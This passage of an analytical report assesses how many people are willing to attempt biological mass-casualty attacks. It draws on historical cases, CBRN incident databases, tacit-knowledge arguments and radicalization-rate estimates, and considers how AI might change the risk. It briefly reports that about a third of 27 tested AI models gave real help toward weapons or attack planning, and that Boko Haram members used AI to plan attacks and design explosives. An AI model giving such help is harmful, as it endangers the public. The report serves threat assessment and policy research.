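Skeptics about the threat of mass-casualty biological attacks argue that most terrorists' goals depend on people surviving. Political groups use violence to get attention, win concessions or gain standing. Torres gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity. Righetti points out that a bombing or an assassination can attract attention much more easily than a pathogen can.

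Contagion is a further deterrent, because a disease that spreads freely will reach the attacker's supporters, relatives and allies. Jihadist groups seem to have directed their scientists toward non-contagious weapons for this reason. The argument is strong enough to exclude most known terrorists from the pool, at least for epidemic attacks, and the usual objections to it concern people outside that group.

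One reply is that a lone actor has fewer allies to protect, answers to no constituency and may feel no loyalty to any group. Righetti also cites evidence in Torres's 2018 paper of online communities whose members discuss pathogens openly and accept that bystanders would die. A person like Harris, who claimed to hate everyone, would presumably worry little about harming friends.

The reply works less well for lone actors in general. Many of them see themselves as fighting for a nation, a religion or a race, even if nobody gave them orders. Even Bartkus had enemies in mind and wanted an audience, though he might seem to have had no side. GNET found that he used media to give his act meaning and connect it with earlier extremist attacks. A person who wants recognition has some reason to want others to survive, since only survivors can give it.

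Wanting attention could also make an epidemic more attractive. Righetti notes that somebody might choose it because nobody has done it before and the shock would be enormous. And if terrorists are often poor strategists, as some researchers argue, they might start an epidemic even if it would damage their cause. The own-side argument is therefore a reason to think that most attackers would avoid contagious weapons, but it cannot establish that all of them would.

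Another reply is that people who want human extinction would not carry out smaller attacks, so they would not appear in the historical record. Torres makes a similar point about negative utilitarians, who might become dangerous only once world-ending weapons were widely available.

This is a good reason not to treat an empty record as proof that such people don't exist. But the record of attacks would be the same whether there were many silent extinctionists or none, so the reply doesn't support any particular number. The Palm Springs bombing also fits it badly. Bartkus believed that life itself was the problem, and by the logic of the reply he should have seen that bombing a single clinic would achieve nothing, but he did it anyway. If people with such beliefs sometimes commit small, pointless attacks, the rarity of those attacks is some evidence that people ready to act on the beliefs are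 rare too, though a single case can't show how strong that evidence is.

### Research on "existential terrorism"

A small academic literature addresses the most extreme version of the threat. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) apply that term to attempts to cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilization. They admit that this stretches the usual meaning of terrorism, which involves sending a message to an audience. A successful attacker might leave no audience, in which case the message might be for God, nature or nobody.

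On motive, they first argue that among 8 billion people with every kind of belief, trauma and mental illness, it is all but inevitable that "at least a handful" will want to wipe out everyone. This is probably right, but it gives little reason to think that any of those people could carry out a biological attack. If "a handful" meant five people scattered at random among the 8 billion, the chance that at least one was among the roughly 100,000 people already able to carry out such an attack would be about one in 16,000.

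Kallenborn and Ackerman find more reassurance in the difference between individuals and groups. An individual can have any motive, however strange, but is much less likely to have the necessary abilities. Groups are more capable, but their members need to agree on what they are doing. People join violent groups for many reasons, including family ties, romance and a taste for excitement, and few of these would lead someone to accept the end of the world. A group would need a shared ideology that calls for that end, and only a few ideologies do.

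They name three possible motives: the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, extreme environmentalism, and strong negative utilitarianism. At the time, they knew of no violent group or individual that had explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism. Bartkus came close two years later, but he opposed birth, which is not the same as wanting to kill everyone alive.

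Overall, they conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. In a shorter version, *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, they write that such motives are "by no means common among terrorists" but do occur. They also acknowledge that the evidence is poor, because there is no successful attempt to study and the failed ones may differ from one that would succeed.

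This conclusion does not apply directly to epidemic attacks. Kallenborn and Ackerman mostly doubt that any disease could kill everyone, given natural limits on its spread and the ability of societies to respond. They have little doubt that terrorists with biological weapons could cause mass casualties. Their reassurance about groups also depends on individuals being unable to act alone, which AI might change. If an AI system could replace skilled accomplices, an attacker would no longer have to find people who shared the same wish. Laboratory trials have not shown that AI can do this yet, but Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument would need revising if it could.

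### From approval to months of work

Righetti distinguishes three groups that discussions of this subject often treat as one: people who would tell a survey that a pandemic would be good, people who would press a button to cause one, and people who would take real steps, on their own initiative, to build a pathogen. Only the last group is willing in the sense used here. Righetti chose the one-month minimum because the laboratory work would take at least that long.

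Linkola's best-known remark belongs to the second group. He said that if there were a button he could press, he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if it meant that millions of people would die. Kallenborn and Ackerman rightly quote this as evidence of an extreme environmental motive, but pressing that button would take no effort, could not fail and would be over in a second. Someone planning a biological attack would have to stay committed for months, while experiments failed and the risk of arrest grew. In that time a person can get bored, fall in love, find a job, run out of money or change their mind. The misanthrope who emailed the president was even further from acting, because he wanted someone else to do the killing.

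The doomsday-button test is therefore useful for finding out what people want, but it overstates how many would work to bring it about. This affects how much weight to give Torres's cases. Righetti considers only about three of the 2018 paper's 15 case studies close to what an epidemic attacker would look like: Kaczynski, Harris and a member of Aum Shinrikyo. The others may have expressed similar wishes, but Righetti did not think their behaviour came close enough.

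The three groups are not neatly nested. Someone might work on a biological attack without approving of mass death, as the suspected motive for the anthrax letters suggests. People might also approve of mass death for years without telling anyone.

Psychologists who assess threats use the term "extreme overvalued belief" for a kind of conviction that sometimes leads to violence. Unlike a delusion, it is shared by others in the person's group or subculture. The believer enjoys it, defends it and becomes more committed over time, and the psychologists consider this pattern the most common one among terrorists. Bartkus seems to fit, because he and his alleged supplier met through their shared views. The concept helps explain how an idea from an internet forum can come to dominate someone's life, but it is much less useful for predicting who will act, because most people with such beliefs never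 do.

### How far online statements are evidence

After the Palm Springs bombing, the warning signs looked obvious. FEDagent's *FBI: Palm Springs Bombing an Act of Terrorism* quotes the local police chief, Andy Mills, as saying that people in the bomber's chat rooms "had to have known" and should have alerted the authorities. ABC News also found messages on his accounts that pointed to his plans.

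Research on earlier attackers suggests that this is common. Righetti collects three studies of lone-actor terrorists. In two of them, 26% revealed specific intentions and 21% shared some details of the planned attack. In the third, which used a broader definition, 76% gave something away. But these figures cover only people who attacked. They don't measure how many of the people making threats will attack, which is what anyone reading a forum needs to work out.

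An invented example shows how different the two questions are. Suppose that one person in a million is preparing an attack and that 76% of such people post something alarming. Suppose also that one in a thousand of everyone else posts something similar, as a joke or in a bad mood. Among a million people, there would be an average of 0.76 alarming posters who are dangerous and about 1,000 who are not. Someone who posts such a message is about 760 times as likely to be dangerous as a person chosen at random, which may well justify a closer look. But only about one poster in 1,300 is dangerous, so counting posts would greatly overestimate the number of people willing to attack.

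It can also be hard to tell whether a statement is sincere. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto calls humanity a "virus" and a "cancer", but its subtitle is "A Modest Proposal", the title of Jonathan Swift's satire about feeding poor children to the rich. In 1989 the *Earth First! Journal* printed an appeal, headed "Eco-Kamikazes Wanted", for research on a virus that would kill only humans. Some readers may have taken these texts seriously, whatever their writers intended. Righetti warns that data on extreme online groups probably contain a lot of trolling, and that trolls may make up a larger share of fringe groups than of the mainstream groups used for comparison.

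Online statements can also mislead in the other direction, because some people keep quiet. Knutsson pointed out that a list of people who had expressed omnicidal urges would miss anyone who wanted to kill everyone but had never said so. The figures on earlier attackers may understate this problem, since many terrorists want publicity, while someone who wanted extinction and cared only about succeeding would have good reason to stay silent. Searching instead for people whose moral theories imply that killing everyone would be right would not help much, because it would mostly turn up harmless philosophers. Knutsson mentions an argument that even classical utilitarianism, taken to its extreme, might have dangerous implications.

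Private conversations with chatbots may be more revealing than public posts, since the user has no audience to impress. Mother Jones (2026) reports that only a few attacks have involved chatbots, but that mental health and law enforcement specialists are seeing more high-risk cases. OpenAI had flagged one attacker's activity before the attack and decided not to report it, which angered the Canadian authorities. The specialists' accounts come from confidential investigations, and chatbot use has grown so quickly that more violent people would have chat records even if their number had stayed the same. The cases they describe involve threats to places such as schools and workplaces, and attacking these takes far less patience and skill than causing an epidemic.

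## What past attempts show about motive, skill and failure

People who tried to use biological weapons provide better evidence than people who only talked about doing so. Five cases are documented well enough to answer most questions about what the attackers wanted, what skill they had, how long they kept going and why they stopped.

### Five cases

R.I.S.E. had the most sweeping aim. In 1972 two American college students, Allen Schwandner and Stephen Pera, planned to kill most of humanity and start again with a chosen few. The writer Brendan Koerner reports that Schwandner imagined a group of eight couples. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) reports that they later narrowed their target to five American states around Chicago. They had obtained several kinds of microbe, but causing an epidemic takes much more than having a culture. The plot lasted a few months at most.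 It collapsed when the cultures were discovered, and the two founders fled to Cuba.

In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult with a large commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant food with a bacterium that causes food poisoning. They hoped to keep local people from voting in a county election, a much smaller aim than mass killing. About 751 people fell ill and about 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. The group had enough skill for this purpose. Health investigators did not realize the outbreak was deliberate until after the cult fell apart and some members turned informant.

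Aum Shinrikyo is the hardest case to fit with the others. Its leaders wanted to fulfil an apocalyptic prophecy, eliminate their enemies and take control of Japan, and were willing to kill civilians on a large scale. The cult had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, roughly twice the estimated cost of South Africa's state biological programme.

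The Aum Shinrikyo cult worked on biological weapons from about 1990 to 1993. Tucker counts at least ten attempts to release an agent, all of which failed. Leitenberg reports in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* that the cult never obtained a strain that could cause disease. Its chemical weapons were cruder than it had hoped, but they killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Police then broke up the cult's weapons programme.

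The 2001 anthrax letters came from someone with far more relevant skill. They made 22 people ill and killed five of them. In 2008 the FBI announced that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, was responsible. Ivins had worked there for 27 years, 20 of them with anthrax, and had access to dangerous strains and excellent facilities. He died before any trial, so no court tested the FBI's conclusion. If it is right, he probably did not want mass death. The letters went to particular journalists and politicians, and if he wanted to win support for a vaccine programme, he did not need many victims. The letters stopped within weeks, years before investigators settled on a suspect, so he seems to have stopped by choice.

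Al-Qaeda wanted to outdo the September 11 attacks, and Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) describes how a Pakistani microbiologist and a US-trained Malaysian army captain set up a laboratory for the group in Afghanistan. The biological work began no earlier than 1997 and ended with the American-led invasion in 2001.

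Accounts of al-Qaeda's progress differ. Harmouch writes that the two men obtained anthrax strains, but Leitenberg writes that al-Qaeda never obtained one that could cause disease, and calls its work "extremely incompetent". Both could be right, because some strains are harmless, but al-Qaeda would then still have been far from having a weapon.

The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, had far greater resources. Peter Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy, that the group had some 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City. It used crude chemical weapons dozens of times. Its chemists also made mustard gas, but at lower concentrations than armies used in the First World War. The group's chemical attacks dwindled as it lost its territory. Insurgent groups have shown little sign of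 serious biological work.

### Whether sweeping aims and skill go together

The founders of R.I.S.E. had the most sweeping aim but little skill, while the most skilled attacker probably did not want mass death. This seems to support Amodei's suggestion that ability and motive are negatively correlated.

| Case | Wanted mass death? | Relevant skill | Deaths from biological agents |
|---|---|---|---|
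| R.I.S.E. | Yes, most of humanity | Two students with some cultures | 0 |
| Rajneeshees | No | Enough to cause food poisoning | 0 |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Yes | Trained scientists who failed at basic steps | 0 |
| Anthrax letters (attributed to Ivins) | Probably not | Career specialist | 5 |
| Al-Qaeda and Islamic State | Yes, among their enemies | A few specialists, with poor results | 0 |

Five cases are too few to establish a link between skill and aims. Two of the five attackers did not, or probably did not, want mass death. Even if skill were unrelated to aims, there would be a 40% chance that the most skilled attacker was one of those two.

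The pattern is even weaker evidence because of how cases become famous. A plot attracts attention if its aim was shocking or if it did real harm. Someone with a modest aim and no skill gets no attention, and so does not appear on a list like this one. Leaving such people out makes skilled people look less likely to have sweeping aims, even if skill and aims are unrelated in the population. Nobody on the list combined a wish for mass death with proven biological skill, which is more informative because such a person would almost certainly be famous. However, two rare traits would seldom coincide anyway.

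Aum is a clear exception to the pattern if skill is judged by its scientists' training, its budget and its years of effort, because it wanted mass death and had many of the resources needed to cause it. It fits the pattern if skill is judged by results, but that test risks circular reasoning, because if we call every group that failed unskilled, no failed plot can count against the pattern. The fairest reading is that ambition and scientific training can occur together, but that training and money are not enough.

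The cases are also an imperfect guide to lone actors. Ivins is the only one who clearly meets the definition, since R.I.S.E. planned to have sixteen members and the others were large organizations. None of the attacks that took place depended on a disease spreading from person to person.

### What the databases count

Larger collections of cases reduce the problem of small numbers but have their own biases. Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, looked for every alleged use of biological agents by terrorists, criminals or covert state agents in the twentieth century. The 2001 revision covers 269 allegations. Carus could confirm 180 of them, of which 137 were threats or hoaxes.

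Terrorists were involved in 27 of the confirmed cases, 13 of which were only threats or hoaxes. In the other 14, the group at least showed real interest. Eight groups obtained an agent, five used one or tried to, and only the Rajneeshees are known to have made anyone ill. Of those five, Carus names only Aum as clearly wanting to kill large numbers of people. The others included a British protest group making a political point and the Mau Mau independence movement in Kenya, which apparently poisoned livestock.

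Criminals used biological agents more often than terrorists did. Carus confirmed 56 criminal cases, and in 16 of them the perpetrator both obtained and used an agent. The usual aims were to murder a particular person, extort money or frighten someone. Carus lists no criminal case with mass murder as its objective. This supports the pattern in the five cases, but the same caution applies because most of these crimes needed much less skill than an epidemic attack would.

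The apparent rise in cases in the 1990s may partly reflect how hard researchers looked and how many hoaxes reached the newspapers. Carus dates 153 of the 180 confirmed cases to that decade, but a few more years of searching changed the trend considerably. An earlier version of the survey placed only three of 12 terrorist cases in the 1990s, while the revised one places 19 of 27 there.

The University of Maryland maintains the main modern collection, the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) Event Database. The version Righetti used contained 581 attempts to obtain such a weapon, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. The success rate was lower for biological agents, at 26 of 130 (20%), and individuals acting alone succeeded about as often as the rest.

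A later version has 593 events between 1990 and 2024. According to Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, 284 of these got as far as an attack or attempted attack, and 28 of the 284 involved a biological agent. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the data has involved a toxin, which is a poison made by a living thing and cannot spread from person to person. About three-quarters of all events involved chemical weapons. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) gives a similar share and calls CBRN terrorism of every kind extremely rare.

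Binder gives a success percentage for each ideology, meaning the share of events that reached an attack or attempted attack, whether or not anyone died. By that measure, all of Aum's failed releases could count as successes. The events are also not independent. Aum, al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State produced the three main surges in attacks, and a single report by the Chinese government added 22 events by one group in 1998. The number of events is therefore a poor measure of how many separate groups or people wanted such weapons.

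Other biases push in different directions:

- The Maryland researchers use only public sources. The United States accounts for about a fifth of events, probably in part because its courts publish more than those of other countries.
- Successful attempts are easier to notice than failures, so the success rates are probably too high.
- Police may never publicize a plot they stop early. Some specialists told Righetti that, for the toxin ricin, the true number of people in the United States with an intention to use it was more than 30 times the number in public records.
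- An attack may pass for a natural outbreak. Investigators missed the Rajneeshees' attack even though it made hundreds of people ill.

A companion database covers 541 individual attackers and plotters. The Maryland researchers could establish the education of only 148 of them, of whom 105 had at least some university education. Reporters and prosecutors may be more likely to mention a degree than the lack of one, so these figures do not show that most plotters are well educated. Binder concludes that most of the attackers and plotters lacked significant chemical or biological skills, and that sophisticated biological cases were extremely uncommon and limited to criminals with inside access.

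Deadly attacks did not always require education. Twelve individuals carried out plots that killed at least five people each, killing 203 people in total. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. These attacks show that unskilled people can kill with some unconventional weapons, but on a far smaller scale than an epidemic attack would.

Researchers have also compared people and groups who pursued biological weapons with terrorists who did not. The type of actor and their ideology best predicted pursuit in regression models covering 1990 to 2016, which estimate each factor's effect while holding the others fixed. Pursuit was less common in ethnically diverse countries and, on weaker evidence, in well-governed ones. The models could not separate the effect of acting alone from the effect of living in North America, because so many of the individuals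 were American. The models also predict who will show an interest, which is much easier than succeeding.

### Too hard, or too rarely wanted

The small number of past biological attacks could mean that they are too hard or that hardly anyone wants to carry one out. Counting attempts as well as attacks does not show which explanation is right, because people who know that an attack would be hard may never start.

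An invented example shows why the difference matters for AI. In one country, 100 people a year would attempt an attack if it looked feasible, but the difficulty deters 95 of them. In another, only five people a year want to try, and all five do. If 1% of attempts succeed, each country will have one successful attack every 20 years on average, and nobody could tell from the records which country is which.

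Now suppose AI raises the success rate to 3%. In the second country, successful attacks become three times as common, or about one every seven years. In the first, the better odds might also persuade the other 95 people to try. Those 100 attempts a year would produce three successful attacks, 60 times the old rate. This is an upper limit because it assumes that everyone who was put off now tries. Still, AI could do far more damage if difficulty has been discouraging people than if few people wanted to attack in the first place.

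There is evidence for both explanations. Aum and al-Qaeda wanted biological weapons, spent years on them and failed, so difficulty stopped some willing people. Abandoned plots suggest the same. Binder found 32 CBRN plots that the plotters gave up on, and in 12 of them the same people still wanted to kill and went on to plan a conventional attack.

The best evidence that few people want to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack comes from people who already have the skill. If Righetti's estimate of roughly 90,000 able people is even close, difficulty cannot explain why almost none of them has attacked, so most must not want to. This is weaker evidence about the motives of people who lack the skill, whom AI would affect most.

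A third explanation, from Harmouch, is that governments stopped the attacks. On this view, al-Qaeda had the ambition and perhaps the technical ability, but the United States and its allies raided its laboratories, killed or captured its specialists and disrupted its plots. Harmouch quotes Michael Morell, a former acting head of the CIA, who gives most of the credit to American intelligence agencies. Both have an interest in this account, because Morell was praising his former agency and Harmouch runs a counterterrorism consultancy. The account is still plausible for al-Qaeda, because its laboratory operated until soldiers occupied it.

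Prevention explains the other cases less well. Aum worked on biological weapons for years without police stopping it, and nobody caught the Rajneeshees or the sender of the anthrax letters before they attacked. Al-Qaeda's recent history is a partial test of this explanation. Harmouch argues that pressure on the group has eased since American forces left Afghanistan, and cites a UN report of up to eight new training camps there. If pressure was the main obstacle to its biological work, that work should have resumed. Harmouch documents several publications since 2022 in which senior figures call for weapons of mass destruction, but no new biological laboratory. The group may have hidden one, or it may be too soon to tell.

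If prevention matters most, the effect of AI depends on whether it makes plotters harder to catch. Lone actors already take longer to catch than groups. Research that Righetti cites found an average of 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups. Large groups can combine more kinds of expertise, but each extra member might reveal the plot. An AI system that replaced accomplices would therefore also make a plot harder to detect.

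### Tacit knowledge and organization

Aum had money, equipment and scientific knowledge, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* suggests an explanation in tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and from one another and cannot fully write down. A cook following a recipe for the first time often gets a worse result than its author, despite having the same information. Laboratory work can be similar, because researchers must adapt a published method to their own equipment and often need experience to recognize what has gone wrong.

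Organization matters because this kind of skill rarely belongs to one person. Specialists have to work together, admit mistakes and learn from failures, and secrecy makes this harder. Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, argues that analysts pay too much attention to the spread of technology and too little to the social conditions needed to make it work.

Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer whom Harmouch quotes, described al-Qaeda's weapons programme as "highly compartmentalized" and treated this as a sign of professionalism. Compartmentalization protects a programme from informers, but it also keeps its scientists from helping one another, which can make the group less competent in the laboratory.

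General education is a poor guide to the threat, partly because tacit knowledge is so important. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks on Western targets. According to CTC Sentinel, more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. The masterminds all had degrees. They were capable, but an engineering degree gives no hands-on experience of growing viruses, and the attacks were bombings and hijackings.

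There are good replies to the argument about tacit knowledge. Righetti notes that many claims about it rest on cases from the 1980s and 1990s. Since then, laboratory methods have become simpler, and people can learn from videos and courses that did not exist when Aum was active. Talent also varies, so a task that takes most students months may take a few much less time. Some supposedly tacit knowledge may not be tacit. When virologists wrote questions they thought only people with hands-on experience could answer, AI models answered them well.

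That last point shows that experts can explain more of what they know than they realize. But the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that novices still struggle to turn good advice into finished work, as one would expect from Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. The trial tested only part of that argument, because its participants did not have to work in secret.

The argument is also less reassuring about lone actors than about groups. Aum's problems with management and internal secrecy would not affect someone working alone, but that person would have to learn every skill and would have no colleague to spot mistakes. An AI adviser might help with this if it could see enough of the work to notice what was wrong.

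### Warnings since 1986

Leitenberg, writing in the late 2000s, accuses American officials and experts of exaggerating the threat of bioterrorism for more than two decades. He traces this to 1986, when Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official, argued that advances in biology and the worldwide spread of technology were making biological weapons more dangerous. Biology advanced enormously over the next two decades, but state weapons programmes did not multiply as officials had said, and terrorists' efforts remained rare and mostly incompetent.

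Several warnings gave time frames or odds. Carus reports that Clinton administration officials told a Senate committee in 1998 that an attack within ten years was highly likely. In 2005 Senator Bill Frist called a biological attack in the next ten years "inevitable". The same year, experts surveyed for Senator Richard Lugar put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%, according to Righetti.

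These forecasts are hard to score. The anthrax letters could count as fulfilling the 1998 warning. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombs of 2006 and 2007 could count as the attack forecast in the Lugar survey, although Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the network behind them, told Bergen that people were being killed by the explosions, not the chlorine. Frist's prediction failed if he meant a mass-casualty attack, which was the subject of most of these warnings.

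Leitenberg thinks the underlying mistake was to confuse vulnerability assessment, which estimates how much harm a competent attacker could do, with threat assessment, which examines whether any such attacker exists. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents with a model that combined more than a million sets of variables, but the probabilities came largely from experts' judgement. Leitenberg argues that little intelligence about real terrorist programmes was available for the model because few or no such programmes existed.

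A test of whether an AI model can give accurate laboratory advice is also a vulnerability assessment. It can reveal a real weakness, but it does not measure how many people would exploit it.

False alarms can do great harm. CTC Sentinel describes how fear that Iraq might give terrorists weapons of mass destruction helped lead the Bush administration into a war that killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. Alarm can also interest terrorists in a weapon. In a 1999 message, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by saying how easy they were to make.

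Leitenberg concludes that American alarm provoked al-Qaeda's biological programme. The message is unusually direct evidence that publicity attracted the group's interest, but al-Qaeda might have become interested anyway. Harmouch reports that the group had already tried to buy uranium in the 1990s. Public warnings about AI might similarly increase the number of people willing to attempt attacks, as well as the resources for stopping them.

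The current warning could still be right even though past ones were exaggerated. Feith and later officials were wrong about when advances in biology would lead to attacks, but an obstacle that has lasted for decades can disappear quickly. Their errors show that the spread of technology is not enough to support such a warning, which should also rest on evidence that people without special training can now do something they could not do before.

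### How far the old lessons still hold

Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel, accepts most of the sceptics' account of the past. He agrees that fears after September 11 were badly inflated and that terrorists produced only crude weapons. But he thinks that because of AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things from designed genetic material), terrorists will now "likely be able to create pathogens" in ways that earlier militants could not.

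Bergen's evidence varies in strength. In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed by an AI program. The viruses infect bacteria, and Bergen grants that such work is still highly complex and needs special laboratories. The work shows that AI can extend what experts do, but not that it can help someone with no training.

A more relevant test, by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, put queries about weapons of mass destruction to 27 AI models. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave what the testers considered real assistance with making such a weapon or planning an attack. This is worrying evidence about safeguards, but the testers assessed only the answers, so the result does not show how many people could have acted on them.

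The most direct evidence about terrorists' use of AI comes from Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of the Islamic State had trained them in person to use it. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction, but it shows that a violent group will adopt AI for practical work and teach others to use it. Other terrorists may do the same.

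Bergen also finds the present warnings more credible because they come from AI industry leaders instead of politicians. This is a weak argument, because those leaders have commercial and political interests of their own, and knowing their products well does not make them experts on who wants to commit mass murder.

The attack data do not yet show an increase. Binder finds that ideologically motivated CBRN events have generally declined since about 2000, and that no year after 2017 had more than ten. Biological tools became cheaper and easier to use throughout that period. If access to technology were the main limit on attempts, we would expect the number to have risen, though better policing and the defeat of the Islamic State could have offset an increase. The data also end in 2024, before the AI models that now cause the most concern, so they cannot show those models' effects.

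The lessons from the 1990s about skill are therefore the least reliable. Aum's scientists would have better methods and advice today, so we cannot assume that they would fail in the same way. New tools affect the lessons about motive much less. The Rajneeshees wanted to win a local election, and Ivins, if he was the culprit, apparently wanted something other than mass death. Better technology would not have given either a reason to start an epidemic.

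## Estimating how many people are willing

Researchers have to infer the number of willing people from violent acts and extreme beliefs, which leave more traces than willingness alone. They can't measure it in a trial, as they can laboratory skill, because they can't recruit people who want to start an epidemic. They express the estimate as a radicalization rate, the number of people per million who become willing each year. At a rate of 0.1 per million person-years, one person in ten million would begin a serious attempt each year.

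Rates of terrorism of all kinds give a sense of how many people are willing to commit violence. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (rosehadshar, 2022) divides the number of terrorist attacks in 2010–2019 by the size of various populations. The rate was about 1.45 attacks a year per million people worldwide and 0.3 in Western countries. Among specific groups, it ranged from 57 for Northern Irish nationalists to 0.01 for active American environmentalists. Very few people commit violence even in a group selected for approving of it. Among American Muslims who had told pollsters that suicide bombing was sometimes justified, the rate was 23 per million, or one attack a year for every 43,000 people.

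Hadshar warns against ranking the groups, because some of their sizes come from a single survey and their definitions don't match. The figures also count attacks rather than attackers, and one person can carry out several. Most of the attacks killed nobody, and Hadshar concludes that attacks meant to kill everyone must be far rarer. An estimate for epidemic attempts that comes close to the Western figure of 0.3 therefore needs special justification.

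### Counting incidents

Righetti estimates the radicalization rate in two ways. One is to count past acts that resemble an attempt to start an epidemic, then divide that count by the product of the number of people who could have committed them and the number of years.

The most direct count uses the University of Maryland's database of unconventional weapons. It lists 48 individuals who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, of whom 13 wanted something other than a toxin. Where their education is known, at least half had been to university. Righetti therefore assigns half of the 13 to a population of 21 million graduates over 30 years:

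6.5 ÷ (21 million × 30) ≈ 1 in 100 million per year

Many of these people probably had no interest in an epidemic, since criminals who use biological agents usually want to murder or frighten someone in particular. That makes the figure too high. But the database contains only three plots at the earliest stage, so it has probably missed many others. Righetti thinks the two errors roughly cancel, though the missing plots may matter slightly more. This is a guess, because nobody knows the size of either error.

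In a review of past cases for Righetti, Hadshar asked the stricter question of whether the people involved would have pursued a pandemic agent if biology had made it feasible. She found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones. After adjusting for uncertainty and education, she estimated about 2.5 relevant cases since 1970, or 1 in 450 million per year. All seven cases were groups, including al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and R.I.S.E. Using them to estimate how often lone actors become willing assumes that individuals and groups become willing at about the same rate, and there is no evidence for that.

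Other kinds of violence have better data but are less similar.

| Comparison | Cases | Population | Rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 6 since 1970 | 333,000 pilots | 0.33 |
| All US mass shootings | 845 in 1976–2018 | 250 million adults | 0.08 |
| Public US mass shootings | 158 in 1976–2018 | 250 million adults | 0.015 |
| Pursuit of biological agents other than toxins | 6.5 since 1993 | 21 million graduates | 0.01 |
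| Plots against US presidents | 32 since 1945 | 175 million adults | 0.0025 |
| Hadshar's review | 2.5 since 1970 | 21 million graduates | 0.0022 |

Righetti expects attempts to cause an epidemic to be more than ten times rarer than pilot murder-suicides or mass shootings, and so treats those rates as upper limits. He treats the rate of plots to kill a president as close to a best guess. Fewer people probably want to kill vast numbers of strangers than want to kill a president, but a president is a very specific target, and some plots never become public.

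Pilots are the most instructive comparison, because they are skilled and screened, and every one of them can already kill a large number of people without learning anything more. About one in three million pilots uses that ability each year. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the calculation uses the number of pilots in 2020 for the whole period, and there were fewer in 1970. But crashing an aircraft takes minutes, while this report counts people as willing only if they would keep working for at least a month.

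### Counting believers

The other method is to start with people whose beliefs could justify causing an epidemic and estimate how many would act on those beliefs. Righetti gives a range for each step and runs a simulation. The percentages below are the geometric means of each range's endpoints, which suit quantities that vary by large factors. They reproduce the simulation's median results.

1. The United States has about 210 million people of working age.
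2. About 0.16% of them, or 330,000, hold beliefs that could justify an epidemic.
3. About 8% of those, or 27,000, support violence in the name of such beliefs.
4. About one in 60,000 of these extremists acts violently in a given year, which gives 0.45 people.
5. About 22% of those who act would try to cause an epidemic, which gives 0.1 people a year.

The result is 0.1 attempts a year in the United States, or one every ten years, with a 90% range of 0.006 to 1.7 a year. If the 20 million graduates worldwide made attempts at the same rate as Americans in general, they would make about one a century.

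The estimated number of believers is based largely on Reddit membership. Forums for misanthropes and antinatalists have 5–12% as many members as the main environmental forum. Righetti applies ratios like these to the 20 to 40 million Americans in each comparable mainstream group, which gives 1 to 4 million misanthropes, up to 800,000 deep ecologists (people who value nature for its own sake and often want far fewer humans) and up to 40,000 people with apocalyptic beliefs. The simulation uses a much lower figure of 100,000 to 1 million for all three groups together. The reduction presumably allows for trolls and casual members, but no calculation supports it. The people counted might tell a pollster that humanity deserves a pandemic, but almost all of them are harmless.

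The share who support violence comes from polls. About 8% of American Muslims told pollsters that suicide bombing in defence of Islam could be justified, and about 2% of right-wing Americans said political murder could be. Righetti multiplies this range by up to four, assuming that people with extreme beliefs are more likely to support violence in the name of those beliefs.

The rate of action has the best data. Each year, about one in 6,300 of the American Muslims who approved of suicide bombing joined a foreign jihadist organization, while about one in 115,000 carried out a terrorist attack at home. Among right-wing Americans who approved of political murder, there was about one attack or plot a year for every 22,000 people and one killing for every 650,000. Righetti uses a range from one in 6,000 to one in 600,000. Joining a foreign jihadist organization is arguably most like a month of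 sustained effort, which would favour the higher rates. But recruits have comrades, instructors and a cause that others admire, all of which a lone extinctionist lacks.

The last step is the weakest, because no data support the assumption that 10–50% of violent believers would choose an epidemic. Most of the violent believers already described chose something else. Kaczynski posted bombs, James Lee took hostages and Guy Edward Bartkus blew up a car. If the true share were 1%, the estimate would fall from one attempt in ten years to one in more than two hundred years. The simulation also varies this share by only a factor of five, while it varies the rate of action by a factor of 100, even though the evidence for that rate is far better. The overall range is therefore probably too narrow, especially at the low end.

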